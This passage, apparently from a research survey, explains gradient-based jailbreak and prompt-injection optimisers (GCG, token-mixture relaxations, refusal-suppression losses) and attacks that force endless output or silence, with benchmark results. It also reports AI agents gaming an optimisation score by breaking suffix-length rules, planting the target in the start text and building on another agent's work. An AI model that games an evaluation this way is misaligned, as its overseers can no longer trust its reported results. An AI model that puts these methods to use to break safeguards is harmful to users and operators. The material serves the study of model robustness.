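| "lamp" | (3, 0) | −6 | +3 |
| "spoon" | (1, 2) | −4 | +1 |
| "river" | (1, 1) | −3 | −1 |
| "cloud" | (0.5, 0) | −1 | −0.75 |

The top-ranked token is "lamp", which overshoots the low point and raises the loss from 1.25 to 4.25. The second-ranked token also raises the loss. An attacker who computes the exact loss for each of the top three tokens finds that the third, "river", lowers it to 0.25.

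The prediction here is off by exactly the squared distance between the two embeddings, because the loss is a simple quadratic. In a real model, no such formula exists and the prediction can be too high or too low, so a token with an unpromising gradient may turn out to be excellent. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo et al., 2024) points out that k = 1 would be enough if the gradient were perfectly accurate. On this view, the attacker needs hundreds of tests per step because the gradient is inaccurate.

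Xu and colleagues attribute part of the inaccuracy to the dot product, which is larger for tokens that are farther away as well as for those in the right direction. Their method first shortlists the tokens whose direction best matches the downhill direction, then favours those with a large predicted drop. In the example, "river" has the best direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95, against 0.89 for "lamp" and "cloud" and 0.80 for "spoon". A shortlist of one would therefore contain the right token. With a shortlist of three, "lamp" would rank first again, so this method also has to test its candidates exactly.

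### GCG and the optimisers before it

AutoPrompt (2020) combined a gradient shortlist with exact tests before GCG did. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and uses the whole batch to test replacements there, while GCG spreads the batch over all positions. If the chosen position has no useful replacement, AutoPrompt makes no progress on that step.

This change had a large effect, though Zou and colleagues call it seemingly minor. They tried to make models produce each of 100 harmful strings word for word, with 20 optimised tokens as the entire user message. The strings in their benchmark average 16 tokens. AutoPrompt and GCG had the same batch size and number of steps. The other two methods they tested, PEZ and GBDA, search over continuous quantities and convert the result to tokens.

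| Method | Exact strings, Vicuna-7B | Final loss, Vicuna-7B | Exact strings, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Final loss, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 57% | 0.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 3% | 0.9 |
| PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 0% | 4.5 |
| GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 |

Both models are small and date from 2023, so the figures matter now mainly as history. They confirmed Carlini and colleagues' conjecture about better text optimisers. (Zou and colleagues also found that some suffixes worked on models they had not optimised against.)

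The gap between the two best methods shrinks on an easier task, in which the attacker appends the tokens to a harmful request and any real attempt to comply counts as a success. On Vicuna, GCG reached 99% and AutoPrompt 95%. On Llama-2, they reached 56% and 45%. A mediocre optimiser can be enough to get compliance from a weakly defended model, so eliciting exact strings is a better test of the search.

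GCG adds little to AutoPrompt, yet nobody had done this before. Zou and colleagues suspect that this was partly because earlier research on text attacks had concentrated on fooling classifiers, where a junk string that changes the label proves little.

### Optimising embeddings directly

GCG uses the gradient only to rank swaps. Gradient descent on the embeddings themselves uses it more fully and is much easier. In the two-number example, the attacker moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), where the loss is zero. In a real model, an embedding may have 4,096 numbers, and the attacker can adjust each of them by any amount at every position, whereas a text attack has to pick one of 32,000 fixed points.

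But no token has the embedding (1, 0.5). *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) calls such free embeddings "soft prompts", which people use to adapt models to a task. Nobody can type a soft prompt into a text box, and it is useless on another model whose embeddings have a different length or arrangement. The paper cites earlier work in which converting even a well-trained soft prompt to the nearest real tokens made it much worse, which fits Kolter's experience. An attack on embeddings therefore shows what someone who runs the model themselves can make it do, but not that any text has the same effect.

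Text attacks have a milder version of the same problem. An optimiser that works with token numbers may end on a sequence that no typed text produces. For example, it might choose the tokens "tea" and "pot", but the software that splits text into tokens may turn the typed "teapot" into a single token. The attack in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) handles this by converting the tokens to text and back before computing the loss.

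### Mixtures of tokens

Continuous relaxations are a compromise between free embeddings and single tokens. At each position, the attacker gives every vocabulary token a weight, with the weights at least zero and adding up to one, and feeds the model the weighted average of the embeddings:

e(π) = Σⱼ πⱼ · e(j)

A position that is 70% "tea" and 30% "coffee" has the embedding 0.7 · e("tea") + 0.3 · e("coffee"). The weights can change smoothly, so gradient descent can optimize them. Each update takes one forward and one backward pass and changes all positions at once, whereas GCG tests 512 candidates to change a single token.

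The attacker must still convert the mixture to real tokens, usually by keeping the token with the largest weight at each position, and this can undo the reduction in loss. In the two-number example, a mixture of one half the current token, one quarter "lamp" and one quarter "spoon" has the embedding (1, 0.5) and a loss of zero. But the token with the largest weight is the current one, which has a loss of 1.25, and the other two have even higher losses. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, found the same problem in real models, where the loss rose sharply on conversion because the optimised mixtures spread over many tokens. The main methods differ in how they deal with this problem.

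GBDA learns a score for each token at each position. To compute the loss, it adds random noise to the scores, divides them by a number called the temperature, and applies a softmax. At a low temperature, each draw is close to a single token, so the model's input is mostly close to real text. After the search, the attacker draws actual texts from the learned distribution and tests each one. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* explains that some draws fail even when the relaxed loss is low. GBDA worked very well against classifiers, cutting one news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, but in Zou and colleagues' test it failed to make the model produce any of the exact target strings. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, identify a weakness that may explain this failure. Although each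 noisy draw is nearly one token, nothing in the method pushes the underlying distribution toward a single token.

PEZ, from Wen and colleagues, stores an embedding at each position that need not match any real token, and never feeds it to the model. At each step it finds the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient on that text, and applies it to the stored embeddings, where small updates accumulate until a different token becomes the nearest. If PEZ instead reset each embedding to the nearest token after every step, small updates would never change the token. Wen and colleagues designed PEZ to find text prompts for image generators, where its eight-token prompts did about as well as descriptions of roughly 77 tokens from a specialised tool. PEZ also failed on all the exact strings.

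Geisler and colleagues got mixtures to work against chat models with projected gradient descent, a standard attack on images. After an ordinary gradient step, the weights no longer add up to one, and some may be negative. The method subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the remaining weights add up to one. For example, subtracting 0.2 turns the weights (0.9, 0.5, −0.1) into (0.7, 0.3, 0). This tends to remove tokens from the mixture. A second correction limits how spread out the weights are, measured by one minus the sum of their squares, which is 0.42 for this mixture and 0 for a single token. After each step, the method also converts the mixture to real tokens, measures their loss, and keeps the best text so far.

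On one prompt for the model Falcon, this narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens to about 10 per position. With a minute of computing per prompt on Vicuna, projected gradient descent succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%, though the judge only checked for refusal phrases. Projected gradient descent ran 28 steps per second, counted across 25 prompts processed in parallel, while GCG ran 0.3. When Geisler and colleagues removed the limit on spread and another feature that lets the suffix change length, the loss rose only from 0.078 to 0.092, so most of the improvement over GBDA came from the choice of relaxation.

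Hu and colleagues tighten the limit as the search makes progress. Each position may keep about S tokens in its mixture, where

S = exp(number of target tokens the model currently gets wrong)

With ten wrong target tokens, S is about 22,000 and hardly restricts anything. With three it is about 20, and once the model gets every target token right it is 1, so each position holds a single token and the result is real text. When S is not a whole number, the method gives different positions different limits. With one wrong target token, for example, S is 2.7, so 14 of 20 positions keep three tokens each and the other 6 keep two. Reducing S gradually avoids having to round a spread-out mixture all at once at the end.

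On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the adaptive limit gave a success rate of 96%, while constant limits of one, two and three tokens gave 29%, 62% and 0%. Unlike GBDA, Hu and colleagues don't compute the weights with a softmax. With a softmax, the gradient on a token's score would be proportional to the token's weight, so a weight that had fallen to nearly zero could hardly rise again.

Their attack runs 16 searches from different random starts, using 93% of GCG's maximum compute. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 96.2% of the 520 harmful requests in Zou and colleagues' benchmark, against 53.8% for GCG. On the same model, it forced only 32.6% of exact strings, against 41.3% for GCG. Hu and colleagues noticed that the search slows down when the loss is low, because its steps are large and never shrink. They then ran 8 searches and finished the unsuccessful ones with 100 steps of GCG. This hybrid forced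 75.4% of the strings with two thirds of GCG's compute. Mixtures seem better than single swaps at finding a promising region but worse at settling on the exact tokens.

Later relaxations mostly vary the same components. For example, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) adds one loss term that controls how widely the weights spread and another that measures the gap between each mixture and its rounded version.

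### Momentum and gradient scaling

Since a single gradient is an unreliable guide, averaging it with earlier ones can help. An optimiser with momentum keeps a running average

m ← μ · m + (1 − μ) · g

where g is the newest gradient and μ sets how slowly old ones fade, and uses m in place of g. (Some versions omit the factor 1 − μ.) Hu and colleagues' method depends on momentum almost completely. Without it, their success rate on Llama-2 was 4%, against 96% with μ = 0.99. They explain that the limit on the number of tokens makes the gradient at any one point a poor guide, so the search needs the accumulated history.

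MAC, a variant of GCG, applies momentum to the gradient that ranks the swaps. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, this raised GCG's success rate only slightly, from 54% to 56% on Llama-2 and from 92% to 94% on Mistral, another open-weight model. The small gain makes sense because GCG tests its candidates exactly and so already recovers from many bad rankings.

Li and colleagues changed how the software computes the gradient in the first place. Each block of a language model adds a correction to its input, so that

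output = input + R(input)

where R is the block's own calculation. On the backward pass, the gradient flows partly through R and partly along the "skip connection", which carries the input past R unchanged. Li and colleagues multiplied the part that flows through R by 0.5 in every block. With this change, the share of GCG's suffixes that made Llama-2-7B-Chat produce the exact target rose from 54% to 72%, over 100 requests. Combining it with a second technique, which uses the model's intermediate layers, raised the share to 87%. Scaling down the skip connection's part instead reduced it to 0%.

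The scaled gradient is no longer the true derivative of the loss, but it may predict the effect of a whole token swap better, because the true derivative describes only tiny changes. Li and colleagues found that the two parts of the gradient pointed in conflicting directions in most blocks, so they partly cancelled out. They then changed a random token in finished attack texts and copied the resulting activations from either R or the skip connection into a run on the original text. The activations from the skip connection affected the loss much more. This suggests that a swap affects the loss mainly through the skip connections, and that reducing the other part of the gradient removes interference.

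### Thirty-three methods at equal cost

Such results are hard to compare across papers because each paper uses its own models, judges, computing budgets and tuning. *Claudini* (2026) tests 33 existing methods under the same conditions. The researchers removed everything specific to jailbreaking, such as terms that penalise refusals, and gave all the methods the same token-forcing loss. Each target was a sequence of ten random tokens, and the input was only a 15-token suffix. Each method could use 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, slightly more than a standard GCG run uses. This is enough for roughly 290,000 forward passes of a 7-billion-parameter model on 25 tokens.

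The table gives the average loss over five open-weight models, for methods described above and a few others.

| Method | Approach | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG with Li and colleagues' gradient scaling | single swaps | 3.23 |
| TAO-Attack | direction first, then size | 3.26 |
| MAC | GCG with momentum | 3.85 |
| MC-GCG | GCG with several swaps at once | 3.88 |
| Probe Sampling | GCG with a small model to screen candidates | 4.10 |
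| GCG | single swaps | 4.43 |
| Projected gradient descent | token mixtures | 4.44 |
| Hu and colleagues' adaptive method | token mixtures | 4.47 |
| ARCA | one position at a time | 7.11 |
| AutoPrompt | one position at a time | 9.24 |
| GBDA | token mixtures | 11.01 |
| PEZ | stored embeddings | 11.21 |

These numbers are evidently averages per target token, because a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 12. GBDA and PEZ barely improved on that. A loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of 1.2% for each target token, and a loss of 3.23 to 4%, so even the best method was usually far from forcing the whole sequence. Four methods that use no gradients had average losses between 10.5 and 15.7, which supports using gradients for this task even though they are inaccurate.

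On average, the two modern relaxations performed about as well as GCG, although both had appeared much faster or stronger in their own papers. Their results varied widely between models. On Gemma-2-2B, Hu and colleagues' method had a loss of 0.27, the lowest of any existing method in its default form, but on Qwen-2.5-7B its loss was 8.62, compared with 7.62 for GCG.

Tuning mattered as much as most of the new techniques. The researchers took 25 of the methods and used Optuna, an automatic tuning program, to try 100 configurations of each on Qwen-2.5-7B. Plain GCG improved from 4.43 to 3.26, about the same as the best untuned method. The best tuned method, which combines Li and colleagues' techniques, reached 2.51. Some of the apparent progress since 2023 may therefore come from comparing carefully tuned new methods with GCG's default settings. Tuning Hu and colleagues' method improved it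 on Qwen but made it so much worse on other models that its average rose to 6.03.

### AI agents as designers of attacks

In the main experiment in *Claudini*, AI agents tried to improve these methods. An agent received the code and results of all 33 methods, wrote a new optimiser, ran it on a few random targets, checked the loss and tried again, without human help. The agents did not write adversarial text themselves. Most runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which made about 100 attempts on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, moving from one model to the next when progress stalled. The researchers kept two further models for the final test.

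Claude's two best optimisers, versions 53 and 82, both reached an average loss of 1.85 on new targets, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 16% per token.

| Model | GCG | Best tuned earlier method | Version 53 | Version 82 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.16 | 4.17 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 2.33 |
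| Gemma-2-2B (new) | 1.78 | 1.86 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B (new) | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 2.51 | 1.85 | 1.85 |

The gains on the two new models show that the optimisers had not merely adapted to the models Claude developed them on. But neither version beat even untuned GCG on Llama-2-7B, although Claude had spent more attempts on that model than on any other.

The winning method combines two published ideas, Hu and colleagues' adaptive mixtures and Li and colleagues' gradient scaling, with new settings. Claude found the combination by its sixth attempt, which already beat every configuration that Optuna had found on Qwen. Much of Claude's remaining work was tuning, including 46 variants of a single design. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, found the same combination independently and did about as well on Qwen. The few new ideas were mostly ways to help a search that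 had stopped improving, such as replacing random tokens. The researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm, but they think this may be because their set-up only let an agent run complete attacks, not explore smaller questions.

To find out how much the agents relied on earlier work, the researchers repeated the experiment with only GCG in the library, though the agents still had internet access. Claude's best loss on its development targets rose from 0.12 with the full library to 2.12 with only GCG, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Claude found Probe Sampling online and downloaded a small model to use with it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

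The agents also gamed the score. In one run, after about 95 attempts, Claude started making the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searching for lucky random starting points, and beginning each search from the previous best suffix. The reported loss fell sharply, but results on new targets did not improve. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 noticed that the suffix was longer than the target, so it put the target into the starting text. Because models often repeat what they have just read, the loss on new targets fell to 0.04. This was within the rules but did not improve the optimiser, and the researchers excluded it. In the run without the library, GPT-5.5 discovered that a Claude agent was using the same computers and tried to build on that agent's solutions. The researchers stopped the run and went back to an earlier point.

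To test whether optimisers that did well on random tokens would work on anything else, the researchers tried the best ones on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or other data take over from the user's. They gave the model 50 ordinary tasks and added an optimised suffix to the data to try to make it output only the word "Hacked". The best optimisers from Claude and Kimi succeeded every time, while the best tuned earlier method succeeded 82% of the time. None of the agents had worked on this model or on prompt injection. The attacks operated directly on token numbers, and the researchers did not require that a suffix produce the same tokens when typed as text. In a separate experiment, Claude designed attacks that outperformed existing ones on an open-weight safety classifier.

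Tests on random targets measure how well a method optimises, which is only part of what makes a jailbreak work. A jailbreak doesn't need ten exact tokens, since many openings can lead to compliance, and some methods owe their success to parts that the researchers removed. *Claudini* warns that a low rank in its test does not mean a method is weak. On Llama-2-7B, for example, Hu and colleagues' method did clearly worse than GCG on random targets, with a loss of 6.63 against 4.15, but in their own jailbreak experiments on the chat version, it succeeded almost twice as often as GCG.

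## What happens when the suppressed token is not a refusal?

An attacker can use these losses and search methods to target any token, not only refusal tokens. Researchers have used them to make models answer wrongly, write without stopping, stop immediately, or produce material that someone had tried to remove.

### Correct answers

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) searches for short strings that cause the same error on any input from a dataset. In one task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The search used HotFlip's gradient estimate to minimize the cross-entropy of a chosen wrong label, averaged over many examples. On pairs where the first sentence implies the second, putting the word "nobody" before the second sentence cut three models' accuracy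 from about 90% to 0.5% or less.

When a task has only two labels, raising the wrong one is the same as lowering the right one:

−log p(wrong) = −log(1 − p(right))

The right-hand side is the unlikelihood loss on the correct label. Wallace and colleagues also attacked a two-label task, which was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Adding three words cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though the search excluded words that express sentiment.

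The attack on sentence pairs worked so well partly because of a quirk in the training data. Of all the words in the second sentences, "nobody" had the strongest statistical association with contradiction. Words chosen by that association alone, without gradients, did nearly as well, and "no" reduced one model's accuracy to 2.26%. Accuracy on pairs that were contradictions fell much less, by 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict implication when the two sentences share many words, and one fixed word can't create that overlap in every pair.

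These were small, specialised classifiers. A language model can do the same tasks by writing the label as its next token. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) looked for one suffix that would lower the probability of the correct label on five tasks at once. This is harder because the token to suppress changes from one input to the next. A suffix that makes "yes" less likely helps the attacker on some questions and hurts on others. Their loss combines several spellings of the correct label, and compares the probability of each with its probability when the model sees only the words that introduce the answer. That baseline doesn't depend on the suffix, so it affects only how much weight each spelling gets.

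With no worked examples in the prompt, a four-token suffix lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B by 6 to 28 points, depending on the task. The 2019 method, rerun in the same setting, changed it by at most 3 points. The accuracy of Phi-1.5, another small model, fell from 73% to 28% on a task with two possible answers with each of three different suffixes. Guessing would score about 50%, so the suffixes probably made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

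Such a loss is harder to write for a maths problem that a model solves through hundreds of tokens of reasoning, because the probability of the final answer depends on all the text before it. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched without gradients instead. One language model proposed additions to a problem, DeepSeek V3 tried to solve the result, and a third model checked the answer. They kept three sentences from the successful additions that could follow any problem, and tested them on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. Its error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, counting a problem as wrong if any of the three sentences led to an error. On its own, a misleading hint about the answer doubled the error rate, while a remark about how much cats sleep left it unchanged. These effects are small compared with the collapse of the 2019 classifiers.

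### Lowering the end-of-sequence token

A language model ends a response by producing an end-of-sequence token. If the model never produces that token, the software keeps generating text until it reaches a length limit, and whoever runs the model pays for the computation.

The attacker has to keep the token away at every position. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of stopping at successive positions, the chance of getting through n positions without stopping is

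(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With a stopping probability of 0.5% at each position, a response has less than a 1% chance of reaching 1,000 tokens. With 0.01%, the chance is 90%. This chance is the product of the probabilities of not stopping at each position, and its negative logarithm is the unlikelihood loss summed over all positions. When the stopping probabilities are small, the summed loss is close to their sum, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

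Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) minimise the plain sum of the stop token's probabilities in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*. Like any loss on p itself, this sum has only a weak gradient where the model is almost certain to stop. The unlikelihood loss would avoid this problem.

The attacker again has to assume some response text before each position, and Dong and colleagues' attack, Engorgio, optimises this text as well. It learns a mixture of tokens for every position up to the length limit. A second loss term rewards agreement between each mixture and the model's prediction for that position, which makes the assumed response one that the model might really write. The attacker then keeps only the first 32 tokens as the prompt. On LLaMA-7B, the second term raised the share of responses that hit the length limit from 80% to 94%.

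The table gives average lengths in tokens, including the prompt.

| Model | Limit | Ordinary prompts | Prompts asking for long output | Engorgio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-30B | 2,048 | 622 | 1,005 | 2,019 |
| Samantha-7B | 4,096 | 314 | 173 | 3,952 |
| Koala-7B | 1,024 | 358 | 436 | 1,024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1,024 | 313 | 252 | 789 |

Most of these results come from sampling at a low temperature, which favours the likeliest tokens. On another model, StableLM, 98% of responses reached the limit at a temperature of 0.1, but only 33% did at 0.7. More random sampling gives the stop token more chances to be picked and can also lead the response away from the text that the attacker optimised for. Adding a plain request for a long answer before the optimised tokens raised the share at 0.7 to 83%. Dong and colleagues also tested a service that they ran themselves, where one attacker among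 ten users made the others wait much longer.

Reasoning models produce an end-of-thinking token when they finish reasoning and another end token when they finish the answer. In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, Si, Li and colleagues (2025) lower the average probability of both. They also add two terms that raise the probability of certain text. The first is cross-entropy on a long piece of reasoning that the model wrote earlier, restricted to the 1% of its tokens that depend most on the prompt. The second raises the probability of words that tend to open a new line of thought, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They use GCG to optimise a ten-token suffix for each problem.

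On 50 school maths problems, the attack lengthened the average reasoning of a small Llama model distilled from DeepSeek R1 from 574 to 1,914 tokens, and that of a similar Qwen model from 169 to 1,531. Ten random tokens had no such effect. Accuracy didn't fall, and the Llama model's rose from 70% to 92%, perhaps because the extra reasoning helped. An operator who monitored only accuracy would therefore not notice the attack.

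Si and colleagues also measured what each part of the loss contributed on the Llama model:

| Loss | Reasoning tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Long target only | 1,100 |
| Long target and "Wait" words | 1,169 |
| Long target and end tokens | 1,447 |
| All three | 1,914 |

The "Wait" words add only 69 tokens when combined with the long target alone, but 467 when the loss also suppresses the end tokens. This is probably because both terms act where the model was about to stop. Suppressing the end tokens makes stopping less likely, and the "Wait" words give the model something to write instead.

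### Raising the same token

To silence a model, an attacker has to win at only one position. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Silent Guardian*, propose this as a way to protect documents. An author would alter a text before publishing it, so that a language model given the text to copy or analyse ends its response immediately. Zhao and colleagues start from the expected length of the response, which is lowest when the end token comes first, and so they minimise

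−log p(end token at the first position)

The search resembles GCG but changes tokens within the text instead of adding a suffix. To preserve the meaning, it limits replacements to the ten tokens whose embeddings are closest to the original token's, and uses the gradient to pick five of them. Many of the edits change a capital letter or swap a character for a lookalike.

After 15 rounds of edits to short texts, the average probability that the model would stop immediately ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 for Vicuna and from 0.22 to 0.65 for LLaMA across nine kinds of text. The edits to short texts were conspicuous, affecting between a fifth and nearly half of the characters on Vicuna. In passages of 120 tokens, they affected about 6%.

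A bigger problem is that someone who misuses a document will normally add an instruction. When Zhao and colleagues put a request to summarise before protected 40-token passages, Vicuna's stopping probability fell from 0.84 to 0.48 and LLaMA's from 0.49 to 0.11. Even at 0.48, a user who samples a second response will probably get past the protection. The user could also switch models, since short texts optimised on Vicuna gave LLaMA a stopping probability of at most 0.10.

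The same loss works on speech. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, attacked two small versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, which writes a transcript token by token and finishes with an end token. Sound is continuous, so they could use ordinary gradient descent. They optimised a clip of about half a second to raise the probability of an immediate end token when played before a recording. In their main comparison, one clip per model left 93% to 94% of transcripts empty.

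Wong and Shen also tried a looser aim, partial suppression, which averages the loss over the first few positions so that the transcript may end at any of them. They expected this to allow a quieter or shorter clip. In one test on the smallest Whisper model, the looser loss left 98% of transcripts empty, against 80% for the strict loss. On the larger of the two models, the looser loss left only 23% empty, but that optimisation had not converged. Wong and Shen ran most experiments once, so it is unclear which aim is better. A filter that removes high frequencies weakened the strict attack.

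### Supposedly removed knowledge

A developer may have to remove copyrighted or private material from a trained model. Retraining without the material is very expensive, so researchers have developed "unlearning" methods, which adjust the existing weights instead. The usual test is to ask the model about the material, but a model that has merely learned to avoid the subject would pass.

To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, use optimised suffixes as a stricter test. Their method, LURK, takes a question about the Harry Potter books and runs GCG to make the response begin with a phrase such as "Let's meet a famous wizard! Harry Potter is". During the search, a language model checks the continuation for names or terms that are unique to the books and absent from the question. The search stops when the model finds one, and a stronger model then confirms it.

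To and Le applied four unlearning methods. Two badly damaged the models' general language ability, and they report leak rates only for the other two. One of these trains the model to replace distinctive terms with generic ones. The other, Task Vector, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the books and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. The table gives the percentage of about 250 prompts that led to a leak, before and after the suffix search.

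| Model | Original, no suffix | Generic terms, before → after | Task Vector, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-2.7B | 0 | 0 → 5.2 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.7 | 0 → 8.4 | 0.04 → 4.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7 | 15.5 → 53.4 | 29.1 → 79.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.6 | 22.7 → 67.3 | 45.8 → 84.9 |

If a model produces a specific fact that appears in neither the prompt nor the target phrase, the fact most likely comes from its weights. One such leak is enough to refute a claim that the material is gone. However, the criterion for a leak is easy to meet, because the target phrase names Harry Potter, a single related name counts, and the search gives the model many chances to produce one. To and Le had a model that had never trained on the books, but they did not report running LURK on it, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The 5.2% for OPT-2.7B may indicate that rate, since the original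 version of the model leaked nothing without a suffix. A rate that high could explain the results on Llama-2-7B, but could hardly explain those on the two stronger models.

A negative result is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that one search, with one target phrase and a limited budget, found nothing. Carlini and colleagues' test on GPT-2 had already shown that optimisers can miss solutions that exist. OPT-2.7B with Task Vector leaked nothing before or after the search, but it may have had nothing to leak, since the original model showed no knowledge of the books either.

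### Why a stop token is an easy target

The end-of-sequence token has one fixed number in the vocabulary, no synonyms, and the same meaning in every response. An attacker can therefore write it directly into the loss and measure success by counting tokens. By contrast, Soor and colleagues had to list the spellings of each label to suppress a correct answer, while To and Le needed a stand-in phrase and a second model to recognise a leak.

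Even for a stop token, lowering the probability is enough only if the attacker doesn't care what the model writes instead. Engorgio can succeed with any long text. Si and colleagues wanted long reasoning, and got much more of it by adding positive terms. An attacker who suppresses a refusal cares a great deal about what replaces it, and has no single token to suppress.

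## Should a jailbreak raise agreement or suppress refusal?

To get an answer to a request that the model would refuse, an attacker can raise the probability of an agreeing response, lower the probability of a refusal, or do both. Most gradient-based jailbreaks raise the probability of agreement. This often fails, so researchers have tried penalising refusals, choosing a better opening, and scoring whole responses.

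### The affirmative opening

Let x be the user's request followed by the adversarial suffix, and let t be an opening such as "Sure, here is a hot drink". GCG minimises

−log p(t | x)

Zou and colleagues decided against using a complete answer as the target because a request usually has many good answers, and the model may be more likely to write one that the attacker didn't pick. A complete answer also fits only one request, while they wanted suffixes that work on many.

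Specifying the opening of a reply can be enough because each new token depends on the text before it. After "Sure, here is a hot drink:", the name of a drink is a much more natural continuation than an apology. Yin and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which teaches a model to continue text coherently and can conflict with later safety training. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already used this idea by asking the model to start its reply with "Sure". In attacks through pictures, raising the probability of the first agreeing token alone was often enough. A text suffix could make "Sure" likely by changing the subject, so Zou and colleagues had the target reply repeat the request.

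The probability of a real answer has two parts:

P(answer | x) = p(t | x) · P(answer | t, x) + P(answer with a different opening | x)

GCG's objective includes only p(t | x). It relies on the model nearly always going on to answer once it has written t, and it leaves out the probability of answers that open differently.

### Why agreement fails

Sometimes the search doesn't even produce the opening, because likely later tokens keep the average loss low despite an unlikely first token, as in the earlier ten-token example. This problem is called token shift. In a pilot experiment, Zhou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps, sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps, and measured each suffix's success rate. Neither the most successful suffix overall nor the most successful one from the last step had the lowest loss. So the loss ranks suffixes poorly, but the experiment compared success only with the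 average loss, so it can't show that an unlikely first token was the reason.

A fixed opening may also be unnatural for a particular model. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) observed that Llama-3 rarely starts a reply with "Sure" but often with "Here". When they shortened "Sure, here is" to "Here is" and ran GCG again, the final loss was lower, and the success rate stayed the same or rose slightly.

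A bigger problem is that a model may write the opening and still not answer the request. Zhu and colleagues ran GCG four times on each of 50 harmful requests and sorted the responses. They called a response incomplete if, for example, it stopped after the opening, and unfaithful if it changed the subject or was not serious, as when one model treated the request as a question about a video game.

| Model | Answered | Refused outright | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
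| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 13% | 72% | 0% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13% | 46% | 22% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 48% | 17% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% | 4% | 17% | 68% |

Better optimisation did little to improve attacks on the three newer models. Doubling the suffix to 40 tokens lowered the loss but changed their success rates by less than four percentage points. Across all the attacks, a lower loss came with fewer outright refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful responses, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

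Zhu and colleagues then tested the opening without an optimiser, by writing it directly into the model's response (prefilling) and letting the model continue. Outright refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than GCG's. Token shift can't explain these failures, because the opening was already there. In the formula above, P(answer | t, x) was low. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* gives a similar example from Gemma 1.1 7B, where GCG raised the probability of the target opening above 60% and the model then completed the response harmlessly.

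### Adding a penalty on refusals

Yin and colleagues published an early combined objective in November 2023. It adds to the usual cross-entropy on a target the term

α · max(z, β)

where z is the logit of a refusal token and α sets the weight. Once the logit falls below the floor β, the penalty stops pushing it down. They chose the refusal tokens by running the model and looking for those with high logits. Their evidence is a single printed example of a successful attack on Llama-2.

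Zhou and colleagues tested the idea much more thoroughly with their attack, DSN. They argue that refusals are more predictable than harmful answers, which vary widely with the request, so it is easier to specify what to suppress than what to produce. DSN nevertheless keeps a positive target. Its loss is

−Σᵢ w(i) · log p(tᵢ) − α · Σ log(1 − p(refusal token))

The second sum is the unlikelihood loss on a list of refusal phrases. The weights in the first sum follow a cosine curve:

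w(i) = ½ + ½ · cos(πi / 2H)

For a target of H tokens, the weight falls from almost 1 at the first token to ½ at the last. This is a mild correction, but it is enough to change the choice in the ten-token example. Without weights, the total loss was 4.70 for the input that made the first token unlikely and 5.11 for the input that worked. With weights, the totals are 4.65 and 4.05, so the search picks the input that works. (The paper's formula multiplies each probability by its weight before taking the logarithm. Taken literally, this would only add a constant to the loss, so the weights presumably apply to the logarithms.)

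Zhou and colleagues optimised one suffix for many requests and compared DSN with GCG on Zou and colleagues' benchmark, using a trained classifier as the judge.

| Model | GCG | DSN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-13B | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2-7B | 65% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 71% |

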